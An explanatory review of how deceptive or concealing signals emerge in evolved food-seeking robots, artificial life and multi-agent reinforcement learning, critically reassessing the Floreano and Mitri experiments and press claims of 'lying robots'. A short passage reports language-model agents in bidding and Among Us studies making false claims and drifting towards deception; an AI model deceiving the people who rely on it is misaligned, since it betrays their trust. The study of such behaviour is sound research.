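# Deceptive signalling that emerges in evolved robots, artificial life and multi-agent reinforcement learning

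## Signals, conflicts of interest and the two kinds of optimisation

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put groups of ten simulated robots into an arena with one food source and gave each robot a blue lamp that the others could see. The robots competed for the food, and over generations of artificial evolution, most of them stopped lighting their lamps beside it. Their score counted only the time they spent near food and near poison, not whether they used their lamps.

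Researchers have since seen related behaviour in simulated animals, in robots and in learning programs that play games or send each other messages. Some of these agents hide information and some send false information. Most of the terms for this behaviour come from biologists who study animal communication.

### Cues and signals

A signal is an act or emission that selection or training has favoured because of its effect on receivers. A cue also informs others, but was not favoured for that reason. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) gives the example of an injured deer's limp, a cue that shows a wolf the deer is easy prey and does not benefit the deer. Smaldino also points out that signals can evolve without genes, because individual learning and social transmission also select among behaviours. The two terms therefore apply to both evolved robots and trained agents.

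The definition of a signal also depends on the receiver. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) contrasts signals and cues with coercion, such as a push. A push may have evolved to move another animal, but the other animal has not evolved to respond to it. With a signal, both the act and the response are adaptations. A deceiver therefore relies on a response that receivers had some reason to acquire.

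Once others act on a cue, their reaction helps or harms the individual that gave it, so cues rarely stay neutral for long. Selection strengthens a cue when the reaction helps and acts to suppress it when the reaction harms. Smit describes how a dog's bared teeth, at first just a preliminary to biting, let opponents anticipate the attack and flee, and later became a separate threat display. Mitri and colleagues mention a small rodent whose rustling reveals it to a bird of prey. The rodent cannot move silently, but selection can change how it moves and which ground it avoids. Their robots had a similar problem, because those that had found food stayed there, and even random flashing then made the area around the food brighter than the rest of the arena, which drew competitors.

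In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) found that receivers began using a cue almost as soon as it appeared. They evolved pairs of simulated agents on a ring with a nest and five foraging sites. Only the sender could perceive which site held food, and it could send a signal of variable strength from the nest. The evolved senders hardly varied the strength. Receivers relied on timing instead, because a sender came back sooner when the food was near the nest. In all 40 populations, foraging rose above the level that agents without communication could reach, on average 1.4 generations after the senders' timing first depended on the food's location. The pair shared one score, so the sender had no reason to disguise its arrival time.

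### What makes a signal deceptive

*The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) defines deception functionally, without the intention that the everyday word implies. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something Y from a signaller, responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is not the case. For example, if an animal gives an alarm call (Y) when there is no predator (X) and the others flee, the call is deceptive if the caller gains from their flight. If the caller gains nothing, Searcy and Nowicki call it an error. When the definition is applied to a whole population, a signal is deceptive if it leads receivers to respond wrongly and persists because this benefits the signaller.

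Deception of this kind depends on signals being somewhat reliable, where reliability is how well a signal predicts the state of the world that receivers respond to. Searcy and Nowicki count a signal as honest on average if receivers do better by heeding it than by ignoring it, so a signal can meet their definition even if a fair number of its uses are deceptive. Smaldino gives the example of the harmless scarlet kingsnake, whose stripes resemble those of the venomous coral snake. The resemblance protects the kingsnake as long as coral snakes are common enough for predators to keep avoiding the pattern.

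Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, apply the functional approach to AI systems, but they compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's belief, whereas Searcy and Nowicki compare it with the facts. Searcy and Nowicki's definition suits simple agents better, because few people would ascribe beliefs to a robot with thirty connection weights. Others hold that real deception requires an intention to create a false belief, and on their view most of these robots do not deceive.

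*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing the hidden-role game *Among Us*, distinguishes three ways to mislead: falsifying a claim, hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a wrong belief. Agents without language can mislead in similar ways. A robot hides information if it keeps its lamp dark beside food, and it falsifies if it lights the lamp far from food when others have come to associate light with food. An agent can also mislead by action alone, such as by heading towards a place it has no use for, which leaves the observer with no separate message to distrust.

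Whether withholding information counts as deception is disputed. According to Searcy and Nowicki, the biologist Marc Hauser says it does if an animal stays silent when it would typically signal and benefits from its silence, but they doubt this. If an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, its silence over a small find deprives others of useful information, but the call still means what it always meant. By that reasoning, the robots that turned off their lights beside the food broke no convention, since their light had started out as a cue. "Information suppression", which means reducing the information others can get from one's behaviour, is the safer term because it leaves the dispute open.

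### Conflict of interest and stable strategies

A sender and a receiver have a conflict of interest when different responses by the receiver are best for each. The conflict can be partial, as in a mating game from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. Males are of high or low quality, and a female sees only the male's signal. A male gets a payoff of 2 if she mates with him and 1 if she does not, whatever his quality. She gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from declining. Their interests therefore conflict only when the male is of low quality.

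Suppose for now that sending the signal doesn't reduce a male's payoff, that only high-quality males send it, and that females mate only with males who do. A low-quality male who doesn't signal gets a payoff of 1. A rare low-quality male who does signal gets 2, so dishonest signalling spreads. Honesty is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can invade once most of the population plays it.

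This deception works only if low-quality males don't signal too often. If a quarter of the males are of high quality and always signal, and the rest signal with probability *m*, then the share of high-quality males among the senders is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75*m*). A female who mates with a sender gets an average payoff of twice that share, while one who declines gets 1. Mating with senders is therefore better only while the share is above one half, which means *m* must be below one third. Above that threshold, females do better to ignore the signal, and once enough of them ignore it, sending it achieves nothing. In the original game, signalling reduces the payoff of low-quality males more than that of high-quality males. In one equilibrium of that game, high-quality males always signal and low-quality males sometimes do.

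*Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, notes that high rates of unreliable signalling can be stable when ignoring a true signal does receivers great harm and responding to a false one does them little. For example, an animal may die if it ignores a real alarm but loses only a little time by responding to a false one.

A stable strategy need not be good for the group. Smit recalls that ethologists once explained honest threat displays as a way of sparing the group injuries. That explanation fails as soon as one animal threatens regardless of its plans and wins every contest. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, explain that robot swarms have a similar problem. Even a slight mismatch between what benefits one robot and what benefits the swarm can trap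 all of them in a state where no single robot gains by changing its behaviour, although the swarm as a whole could do better. This can also affect how communication evolves, and robots may end up communicating badly because that gives them an edge over their competitors.

### Artificial evolution

Evolutionary robotics breeds robot controllers instead of programming them by hand. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's argument that anyone who wants to generalise about evolution has to look at artificial systems, because so far we have only one evolving system to study. The usual tool is a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs, keeps the best and makes altered copies of them. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication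 in Robots*, used one on an earlier version of the food-seeking robots.

1. **Genome.** Each robot had a string of 240 bits, random at the start. Every 8 bits coded for one number between −1 and 1.
2. **Neural controller.** The 30 numbers served as the connection weights of a small neural network. Ten inputs carried the readings of the food and poison sensors and the amounts of red and blue light in four directions. Three outputs drove the two tracks and switched the lamp. The network recomputed its outputs every 50 milliseconds. It did not learn during the robot's life, and its only memory was a fading trace of the last contact with food or poison.
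3. **Fitness.** A robot gained a point for each 50-millisecond cycle on food and lost one for each cycle on poison, over ten trials of one minute each.
4. **Selection.** Where selection acted on individuals, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents.
5. **Recombination and mutation.** The algorithm paired parents at random and, with a probability of 5%, crossed their genomes over at a random point. It then mutated each bit with a probability of 1%, which comes to 2.4 bits per genome on average.

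The new robots went into new groups of ten, and the cycle ran for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues repeated each treatment 20 times from fresh random genomes. They also loaded evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

The scoring doesn't reward communication. Ten of the 30 weights feed the lamp, and the lamp can affect a robot's score only through what other robots do when they see it. There was room for eight robots at the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. In a group of unrelated robots, a weight that lights the lamp beside food therefore tends to lower the robot's score and leave fewer copies of itself in the next generation. This process requires no reasoning by the robots. Cooperative signals can also arise without being planned. In *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review of such experiments, Cambier, Miletitch and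 colleagues (2020) conclude that communication may emerge even when the fitness function doesn't reward it.

### Reinforcement learning with several agents

Evolution changes a population from one generation to the next. Reinforcement learning changes a single agent during its own training. The agent follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions or messages, and it receives a reward, a number that records how well it did. A policy-gradient method nudges the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. In the simplest such method, called REINFORCE, the change in the weights θ after an action *a* taken on an observation *o* is

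Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gave to that action, R is the reward that followed and α is a small step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes *a* more likely. A positive reward moves the weights that way, and a negative one moves them back.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes what happens when several such agents can exchange symbols that initially have no meaning. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, has no access to their internals, and learns from the task reward alone. In the basic experiments it surveys, the agents share a reward, so a sender gains by making its symbols informative. If the sender gains from the receiver's mistakes instead, the same formula strengthens whatever messages came before those mistakes, while the receiver's own updates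 weaken its response to them. The sender's and receiver's updates then work against each other within a single training run, much as senders and receivers do over generations.

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so it has an opponent of matching skill at every stage. No trick works for long, because a bluff that beats the current copy lowers that copy's reward, and the next round of training corrects for it. Designers often keep older copies among the opponents so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle tactics no longer in use.

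Researchers who study animal behaviour also separate inherited from learned deception. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in free-living mice, describes a scale by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell. The scale places inherited responses, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator, below deceptive behaviour learned through reward. Neither involves an intention to deceive, which is found only at the top of the scale.

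### Emergent and specified deception

Both kinds of optimisation can produce emergent or specified deception. Deception is emergent when designers reward something else, such as food or victory, and misleading behaviour appears because it helps to get that reward. It is specified when designers write deception into the objective, for instance by rewarding a path planner for keeping an observer unsure of its destination. Chen, Fang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They trace most AI deception to incentives that training creates unintentionally, and separately treat "deceptive reinforcement learning", where deception is part of the set-up.

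A simple way to tell emergent deception from specified deception is to delete from the objective every term that refers to what others believe. The robots' fitness function has no such term, so it would not change, but a detour would no longer improve the path planner's objective. Specified systems can show how well a given method misleads and which observers it fools. Only emergent cases can show that deception arises without being specified, and only for the environment in which they arose.

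Games fall somewhere in between. An agent rewarded only for winning may learn to bluff, but somebody chose a game in which bluffing helps players win. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* cites earlier experiments to support the view that deception is an emergent property of optimisation when agents see only part of the situation. That may be so, but the rules of *Among Us* give one side a secret to keep before any optimisation begins.

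Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, ran both versions side by side. Their language-model agents bid for contracts from a client who could not check their claims, then rewrote their own instructions based on how the session had gone. Some agents did this without guidance, while others were told to favour either honesty or deception. Ying and colleagues report that the unguided agents also drifted towards deception. But unlike the robots, which started from random genomes, the six models already made false claims before any rewriting. With no mention of deception in their instructions, they made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round sessions, according to a GPT-4o auditor that could see the true facts. Competition may have strengthened an existing habit, which is a weaker finding than deception appearing from nothing. Ying and colleagues also call deception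 an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their agents revised their instructions only once, after one session, and a single revision cannot show whether a rare honest bidder could invade a population of deceptive ones.

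## How robots evolved false signals about food

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues reported that food-seeking robots evolved honest signals in some populations and deceptive ones in others. All the populations had the same robots, arena and scoring, and differed only in which robots shared an arena and how the experimenters chose the parents of each new generation.

### The arena and the lamp

The arena was 3 metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could see them from anywhere but could not tell them apart from a distance. A paper disc with a radius of 25 centimetres lay under each, grey for the food and black for the poison, and the robot's ground sensors detected the shade only once it drove onto the disc.

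A robot could use blue light to avoid the detour, provided that other robots lit their lamps more often at one source than at the other. Using the lamp carried no penalty, but a robot that drew others to the food risked losing one of the eight places there.

The controller connected its ten inputs directly to its three outputs. To set the lamp, it multiplied each input by an evolved weight, added up the results and switched the lamp on if the total was above zero. Even this rule can make the lamp depend on where the robot is. For example, if the weights linking red light to the lamp are positive and the one linking the food sensor to it is strongly negative, the lamp stays on while the robot sees red light and goes off when the robot reaches the food.

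*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis that retells the experiment, describes a controller with 33 weights instead of 30. The additional input had a constant value of −1, which let evolution give the lamp a default setting even when the robot sensed nothing.

### Four treatments

Floreano and colleagues combined two kinds of colony with two kinds of selection. In related colonies, all ten robots were clones, so relatedness (r), the probability that a receiver is a clone of the sender, was 1. In unrelated colonies, which the experimenters put together at random, r was 0. Under individual selection, the best robots became parents, whichever colony they came from. Under colony selection, every robot in the best 20 of the 100 colonies became a parent, even if it had fed badly.

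For each of the four combinations, 20 runs had working lamps and another 20, with the lamps disabled, served as controls.

Relatedness and colony selection both make it less useful for a robot to hide food from others. If a robot's light brings a clone to the food, the points the clone earns favour the genome they share. If whole colonies compete, a robot's chance of becoming a parent depends on the colony's average, so it can benefit from a neighbour's points even if the two are unrelated. When robots are unrelated and selected individually, they get neither benefit, and a neighbour at the food is only a competitor.

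The effect of signalling has to be measured by comparing colonies with and without lamps in the same treatment, because the treatments also differed without any communication. In the control colonies, which had no lamps, robots in every treatment learned to find the food and stay there, and more than half reached it within the first 30 seconds. Zimmer (2007), in *Evolving Robotspeak*, put the controls' average scores at about 200 points for related robots and 120 for unrelated ones under colony selection, and about 170 and 160 under individual selection. Zimmer attributed part of the related robots' success to politeness at the food, but Floreano and colleagues found no significant difference between related and unrelated robots under individual selection. They attributed the variation among the controls to how efficiently each regime selected good foragers.

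### Honest signals at the food and at the poison

Two signalling systems evolved when the robots were related and selection acted on whole colonies. The robots lit up mainly near the food in 12 of the 20 replicates and mainly near the poison in the other eight.

To compare replicates, Floreano and colleagues took the share of time at the food that robots had their lamps on and subtracted the same share for the poison. The result ranges from 1, for robots that always light up at the food and never at the poison, to −1 for the reverse. To measure how robots responded to light, they placed each one 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its lamp on and checked after ten time steps, or half a second, whether it had moved closer or further away.

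Robots approached blue light in all 12 replicates where they signalled at the food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where they signalled at the poison. Food signallers scored 259.6 on average, and poison signallers 197.0. These scores are 0.43 and 0.33 on Mitri's scale, where 1 would mean spending the whole trial at the food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that signalling at the food works better because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and because its blue light remains visible when a crowd hides the food's red light. If Zimmer's figure of about 200 points without lamps is right, signalling at the poison brought little or no gain, and the food signallers account for the treatment's improvement.

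Yet no population in this treatment switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. If a robot began to light up at the food while its companions still fled from blue light, it would repel them from the food. A robot that began to approach blue light while the others still used it to mark poison would drive into the poison. Either change is harmful unless the other happens at the same time.

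The signals were also honest in the two mixed treatments, which were related robots under individual selection and unrelated robots under colony selection. Warnings about poison were much weaker there, however. Where poison signalling evolved, robots at the poison lit up 18.3% of the time in the first treatment and 24.0% in the second, compared with 82.3% for related robots under colony selection. The weaker convention was easier to abandon, and four populations switched to signalling at the food. According to Mitri, working lamps raised performance by 14.1% for related robots under colony selection, and by 7.1% and 16.7% in the mixed treatments.

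### Lights away from the food

Unrelated robots under individual selection were the exception. In all 20 replicates they tended to light up away from the food, a strategy Floreano and colleagues called deceptive. In 17 of the 20, the robots were still attracted to blue light. Their colonies also did worse than colonies without lamps.

Mitri reported a modest drop of 4.7% in these robots' performance, whereas Zimmer wrote that they ended up performing disastrously. Zimmer also wrote that robots followed the lights even if that meant abandoning their food. The half-second test of attraction could not show this, because it recorded only which way a robot first moved when it was near a lit lamp.

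Other popular accounts misdescribed the experiment itself. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) described clans that helped their own members and lured away outsiders. In the experiment, the ten robots in a colony were either all clones or all unrelated, so no colony contained both a clan and outsiders. The controller also had no input that could identify kin. Abrams, in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, described cheaters that passed poison off as food and heroes that died while warning others. The cheaters loosely describe the unrelated robots, but the heroes have no counterpart in the published method, where a robot at the poison lost points and continued until the end of the trial.

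A subtler problem with the phrase "away from the food" is that the signalling score compares only the two paper discs, which together cover less than 5% of the floor. A negative score means that robots lit up less at the food than at the poison. Robots could get that score by lighting up to draw others across the arena, or merely by going dark when they feed.

### How the attraction could have arisen

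It is odd that robots kept approaching a light that tended to shine where there was no food. Floreano and colleagues offered what they called a potential explanation, which runs as follows:

1. The first robots had random genomes, so they lit their lamps at random.
2. Once robots could find the food, they crowded around it and made that part of the arena bluer than the rest.
3. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food more easily, and attraction to blue light spread.
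4. Once most robots were attracted to blue light, lighting up elsewhere drew competitors away from the food, so this behaviour spread too.

The researchers tested the link between crowding and attraction by making robots flash at random. The robots still evolved to approach blue light, though none could adjust its signals. The 2007 paper mentions this result in one sentence without showing the data, but Mitri and colleagues published an experiment of the same kind two years later. In that experiment, every lamp was on half the time. The area near the food was significantly brighter than the rest of the arena from the third generation on, and robots were significantly attracted to blue light from the tenth. When Mitri and colleagues let signalling evolve, robots lit up about half the time wherever they were for the first three generations, which confirmed that signalling began at random.

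Floreano and colleagues inferred that senders exploited other robots' attraction to the light, which is the step that would make the signal deceptive. They did not report a comparison between robots that lit up away from food and otherwise identical robots that stayed dark, so they had no direct measure of what a sender gained.

A robot doesn't obviously benefit from drawing others towards itself on the open floor, because it is not feeding while it does so. Any space this frees at the food is open to every other robot in the colony, so the sender benefits only if it gets there later and finds less of a crowd. It is easier to see why selection would favour going dark at the food, which directly protects the place the robot already occupies, but selection could have favoured both behaviours.

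Floreano and colleagues had one piece of indirect evidence of deception. Attraction to blue light fell significantly over the last 200 generations, as expected if following the light had become harmful. But receivers also lose their attraction to a light that carries no information, so the decline is consistent with concealment too. The timing is also uncertain, because in results that Mitri and colleagues published later, attraction fell mostly between generations 36 and 200 and then persisted at a low level.

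### Luring or hiding

An experiment with cooperating robots shows that where a robot lights its lamp is not enough to establish whether it is deceiving others. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots with identical genomes. Each pair shared one score, the average fraction of time the two robots spent on the food, so neither could gain from misleading the other. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could perceive the direction the signal came from.

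In one of three runs in a small arena, the robots signalled 99.8% of the time away from the food and 82.5% of the time on it. The partner still made good use of the signal, as the score fell from 0.600 to 0.203 when Montes-Gonzalez randomised its apparent direction. The signal showed each robot where the other was, and its interruptions at the food may also have helped. Looking only at where the robots signalled would therefore have exaggerated how deceptive they were.

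A beacon of this kind can also do harm without being deceptive. Montes-Gonzalez evolved three more pairs in a larger arena, where the pair with a beacon scored 0.229 and a pair that never signalled scored 0.387. The beacon may have misled the receiver, but the sender shared the loss, so the signal counts as an error rather than deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition.

Deception requires that the receiver respond wrongly and that the sender benefit. In the unrelated robots, the attraction to light makes the wrong response plausible, but the claim that the sender benefits depends on the last step of the explanation, which is inferred.

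Mitri, a co-author of the 2007 paper, later moved away from the word "deceptive". Mitri's thesis reprints much of the paper but changes the passages that use the word. Mitri replaces "deceptive signaling strategy" with a signalling strategy that lowered the group's performance, and writes that lighting up far from food evolved to reduce competition, rather than "as a deceptive strategy". After a closer analysis, Mitri concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and instead concealed information by suppressing their signals. In a later summary of the work, *The evolution of communication in robots*, Mitri likewise says only that the robots were selected to suppress the cues they gave off while foraging.

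One reason for the change is that in the later results robots used their lamps less overall, especially near the food. If luring had been the main benefit, one would expect robots to keep their lamps on across the open floor. The thesis describes the overall effect as suppression, but it also reports that selection led robots to signal elsewhere in the arena instead, so it doesn't rule out that some of this light misled receivers.

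Mitri attributes the drop in performance to the 2.3% of robots that were strongly attracted to blue light or strongly repelled by it, which averaged only 0.01. The other 97.7% responded weakly or moderately, and their performance did not differ significantly from the best average in the population, which was 0.29. The small group may not explain the whole drop, because 2.3% of the robots losing 0.28 each lowers the overall average by about 2%, roughly half of the 4.7% gap. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that false lights fooled the whole population, since most robots fed about as well as the best ones. Some of the robots that did badly may have suffered from avoiding blue light.

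### From simulation to physical robots

Floreano and colleagues' physical robots behaved like the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the simulator modelled movement and vision well enough for the controllers to work outside it. It also makes it less likely that the signals depended on a flaw in the simulated physics.

The published demonstration, however, shows cooperation. The paper's photograph shows robots glowing blue around the food, and the film that Zimmer links to shows six robots finding a meal. The paper gives no scores for physical robots and does not compare physical colonies with and without lamps. Six robots also could not have reproduced the conflict of interest, because there was room for eight at the food. Robots with genomes from an unrelated colony might still have turned off their lights there, because their weights were fixed, but this would not have helped any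 of them keep a place.

A signalling system can fail to transfer even when its weights stay the same. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, moved a pair of cooperating robots from a flat, two-dimensional simulation to a three-dimensional one with friction and collisions. In 30 trials, one robot reached the food once and the other never did. Giving the receiver the direction of its signalling partner changed its path, but it still failed to reach the food. This was a bigger change than Floreano and colleagues made, because their simulator already modelled the physical robot closely. Still, the result shows that a signal can persist after a transfer even when the receiver can no longer act on it. A physical test of deception would therefore have to measure how receivers respond to the misleading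 light and what the sender gains, in a group large enough to compete for the food.

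## How evolution suppresses information without eliminating it

In the 2007 experiment, unrelated robots kept approaching blue light even though other robots tended not to light up beside the food. To find out why, Mitri and colleagues evolved such populations under two conditions, with 20 replicates of each. In one condition, the use of the lamp could evolve along with the rest of the robot's behaviour. In the other, each lamp had a one-half probability of coming on at each time step, whatever the robot was doing.

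### Light that the robots could not control

With every lamp flashing at random, the light could become informative only because robots crowded around the food.

Receivers evolved to use this. Mitri and colleagues scored each robot's attraction to blue light from −1 (it moved away from a lit robot in every test) to 1 (it approached every time). The score averaged 0.2 from generation 9 to generation 500, although no robot had evolved to signal.

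### An index of information

Mitri and colleagues measured, from the receiver's point of view, how much the light revealed about the food's location. They divided each robot's all-round camera image into four quadrants and, at every time step until the robot reached the food, ranked the quadrants from most to least blue light. They then recorded the rank of the quadrant containing the food. The shares of time steps at each rank, p₁ to p₄, add up to 1. If the food is in the brightest quadrant 40% of the time, for example, p₁ is 0.4.

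The index is based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy is highest when the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quadrants. Each share is then 0.25, and H reaches its maximum, Hmax = ln 4, or about 1.39. It is zero when the food is always in the quadrant of the same rank. The index of information is the proportion of the maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

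I = (Hmax − H) / Hmax

Suppose the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four terms of H are then about 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28, and I is (1.39 − 1.28) / 1.39, or about 0.08. Even a value this low can matter to a robot looking for food, because one that always headed for the brightest quadrant would be right 40% of the time instead of 25%.

The formula ignores the order of the shares. If they were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so that the food was usually in one of the darker quadrants, I would still be 0.08, and if the food were always in the darkest quadrant, I would be 1. This could happen if robots lit up only at the poison, near the opposite corner. Receivers that approached the light would do badly, but receivers that moved away from it would find the food easily. The index measures how predictable the relation between light and food is, and not whether the light is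 true or false. To tell a misleading light from a helpful one, one also has to know how receivers respond to it. (Mitri later adapted the index to compare groups with different levels of relatedness.)

### How information rose and fell

When the use of the lamp could evolve, the populations began much like those with random light. Information rose quickly and peaked at I = 0.12 in generation 16. Shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 would give about that value.

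Information then fell steeply until generation 46, and from generation 23 onwards it was always lower than in the populations with random light. The robots were using their lamps less, especially near the food. After generation 52, they were much less likely to light up near food than near poison, and in nearly every later generation they were also less likely to light up near food than in the rest of the arena.

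Competition for places at the food probably explains this. Mutation can't, because it tends to make genomes more random, which pushes lamp use back towards one half.

Receivers adjusted more slowly. Their attraction to blue light kept rising for 20 generations after information had peaked, and began to fall only after generation 36. From then until the end it averaged 0.06, meaning approaches outnumbered retreats by about six in every 100 tests.

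Some attraction to light remained even though robots lit up less at the food than elsewhere, because a receiver sees the light of the whole group, and most of the group may be at the food. Suppose that seven of the ten robots are feeding and have their lamps on 12% of the time, while the other three roam the arena with their lamps on 30% of the time. On average, 0.84 lamps are then on at the food and 0.9 in the rest of the arena. But the disc under the food covers only 2.4% of the floor, so the light there is nearly 40 times as dense.

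A robot can also hide its light without turning it off. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and robots, reports that some competing robots still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where others could not see them. Mitri and Keller are among the co-authors, but the source is a personal communication, and the paper doesn't say how many robots did this.

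### Why suppression stopped short of zero

Eleven of the 33 weights fed only the lamp, so a robot could evolve to keep its lamp off completely without changing how it drove. An animal that can't move without making a noise is more constrained, because it would have to stay still to be silent.

Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining light to feedback between senders and receivers. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots are strongly attracted to it. A robot that lights up while feeding soon draws others to the food, so selection against lighting up is strong. As fewer robots light up while feeding, the light becomes a poorer guide and receivers respond to it less. Lighting up at the food then does a robot little harm, so selection against it weakens. Meanwhile, mutation keeps producing robots that light up. If they become common, the light becomes informative again, and both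 attraction to it and selection against lighting up strengthen. The populations settled at a low level of information after about 50 to 100 generations.

A simple formula from population genetics helps to separate the part played by mutation from the part played by the feedback. Let *q* be the share of robots that light up at the food, *u* the chance per generation that mutation turns a dark robot into one that lights up, and *s* the proportion of its offspring that a robot loses by lighting up. While *q* is small, mutation adds about *u* to the share in each generation and selection removes about *sq*. The two balance when

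q = u / s

So even if *s* were constant, some robots would light up as long as mutation continued. The feedback raises their number, because *s* shrinks as the lights become rarer. If *s* is proportional to *q*, say *s* = *kq*, the balance becomes

q = √(u / k)

If *s* were constant, cutting the mutation rate to a hundredth would also cut the share of lit robots to a hundredth, but with the feedback the share would fall only to a tenth. The robots were more complicated than this, since lamp use varied by degree and depended on many genes, but the formula shows why suppression gets harder the further it goes.

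Mitri and colleagues looked for the feedback in their data. For each population and generation, they measured selection by how strongly lighting up near food was associated with poor performance. They checked whether this selection was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light. On average it was, but the correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in just 11 of the 20 populations. The direction fits the explanation, but the evidence is fairly weak. A more direct test would fix the receivers' attraction at different levels and measure how much senders then suppressed their light.

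In an interview for *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (Zyga, 2009), Mitri said that evolution does not necessarily reach an optimal solution, which in this case would have been complete suppression. Mitri writes in the thesis that a model that only calculated the best strategy for a sender would have predicted no signalling and missed the equilibrium. Mitri also suggests there that the same feedback could occur in animal societies that punish cheats. If punishment makes cheating rare, punishing brings little benefit, so selection for it weakens and some cheating survives.

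### What happened with fewer mutations

If mutation keeps some robots' lights on, fewer lights should be on when mutation is rarer. Mitri and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment and cutting the mutation rate, along with the rate at which genomes exchanged parts, to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards. Mutation altered an average of 2.6 of the 264 bits in each genome before the change, and one bit in about every 38 genomes after it. They could not use the low rates from the start, because populations that began with them lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging.

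By the end, robots lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but neither the amount of information in the light nor the robots' attraction to it changed significantly. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the robots having become better foragers, presumably because fewer of them inherited a damaged controller. Their measure of how densely robots gathered at the food rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and the additional robots there made up for each one lighting up less often.

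The result supports the idea that mutation maintains some of the signalling. It also shows that the amounts of signalling and information can change separately, so this is a poor test of whether mutation maintains the information.

The drop from 12% to 8% is also much smaller than expected from the formula, even allowing for the feedback. Perhaps 250 generations were too few, or the populations may have diverged. The standard deviation of signalling near food rose from 0.10 to 0.24. If this is the spread between the 20 populations, as the paper's methods indicate, at least one population must still have lit up at the food more than two-thirds of the time. A population that had a bright lamp when the mutation rate fell may have had too little variation left to evolve a dark one. The decline would then be much steeper in most populations, with one or two exceptions raising the average.

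### Variation among the robots

Weak selection also allowed robots to differ in their behaviour. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 populations at the normal mutation rate. Of these, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Their responses to light also varied. Negative scores, which 32.6% of the robots had, meant that they moved away from blue light more often than towards it, while 36.1% scored more than twice the average.

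These last two figures are less dramatic than they sound. The average score was only 0.05, so a robot could be in the most attracted group with a score just above 0.1. Most of the negative scores were also mild. Mitri's analysis counted robots as strongly attracted or repelled if they scored outside the range from −0.29 to 0.37, and 2.3% of all robots did. At least 30 of the 32.6 percentage points with negative scores must therefore lie between −0.29 and zero. Some of those scores may be noise, because a robot that ignored the light and moved at random would also score below zero in almost half of test runs.

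Robots varied more in their response to light when lamp use could evolve (average standard deviation within a population of 0.15) than when the lamps flashed at random (0.13). The difference is small but in the direction that theory predicts, since traits should vary more when selection on them is weak. Mitri and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why animals with conflicting interests often vary so much in how they signal or hide, as in the many camouflage patterns of some moths. The robot results make that explanation plausible, but they are not evidence about moths. Mitri told Zyga that the team did not claim its robots were the same as any animal and wanted only to suggest what biologists might test.

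### Press accounts of lying robots

Much of the press coverage described this as lying. Popular Science (2009) reported that the robots had learned to lie to each other, citing as evidence that 60% of them kept their lights off when they found food. But those robots sent no signal at the food, true or false. Some of the light elsewhere in the arena may have misled receivers, but the 60% figure doesn't measure that.

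The first robots had random genomes, so there was no honest convention for later robots to abandon by going dark. Popular Science also wrongly reported that the first robots were programmed to light up at the food to help the others. If they had been, going dark while others still relied on the signal would have been closer to deceit.

Other reports attributed reasoning to the robots that avoided blue light. Popular Science described them as looking for liars, and Strickland (2009), in *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*, wrote that they acted on the principle that a flashing robot must be far from food. The controller could not reason this way. Avoiding the light wasn't a good rule either, because the populations as a whole remained slightly attracted to it, and the robots that fed best in Mitri's analysis had a score of 0.09. Weak selection explains the avoidance better.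 Robots that moved away from the light survived because doing so did most of them little harm.

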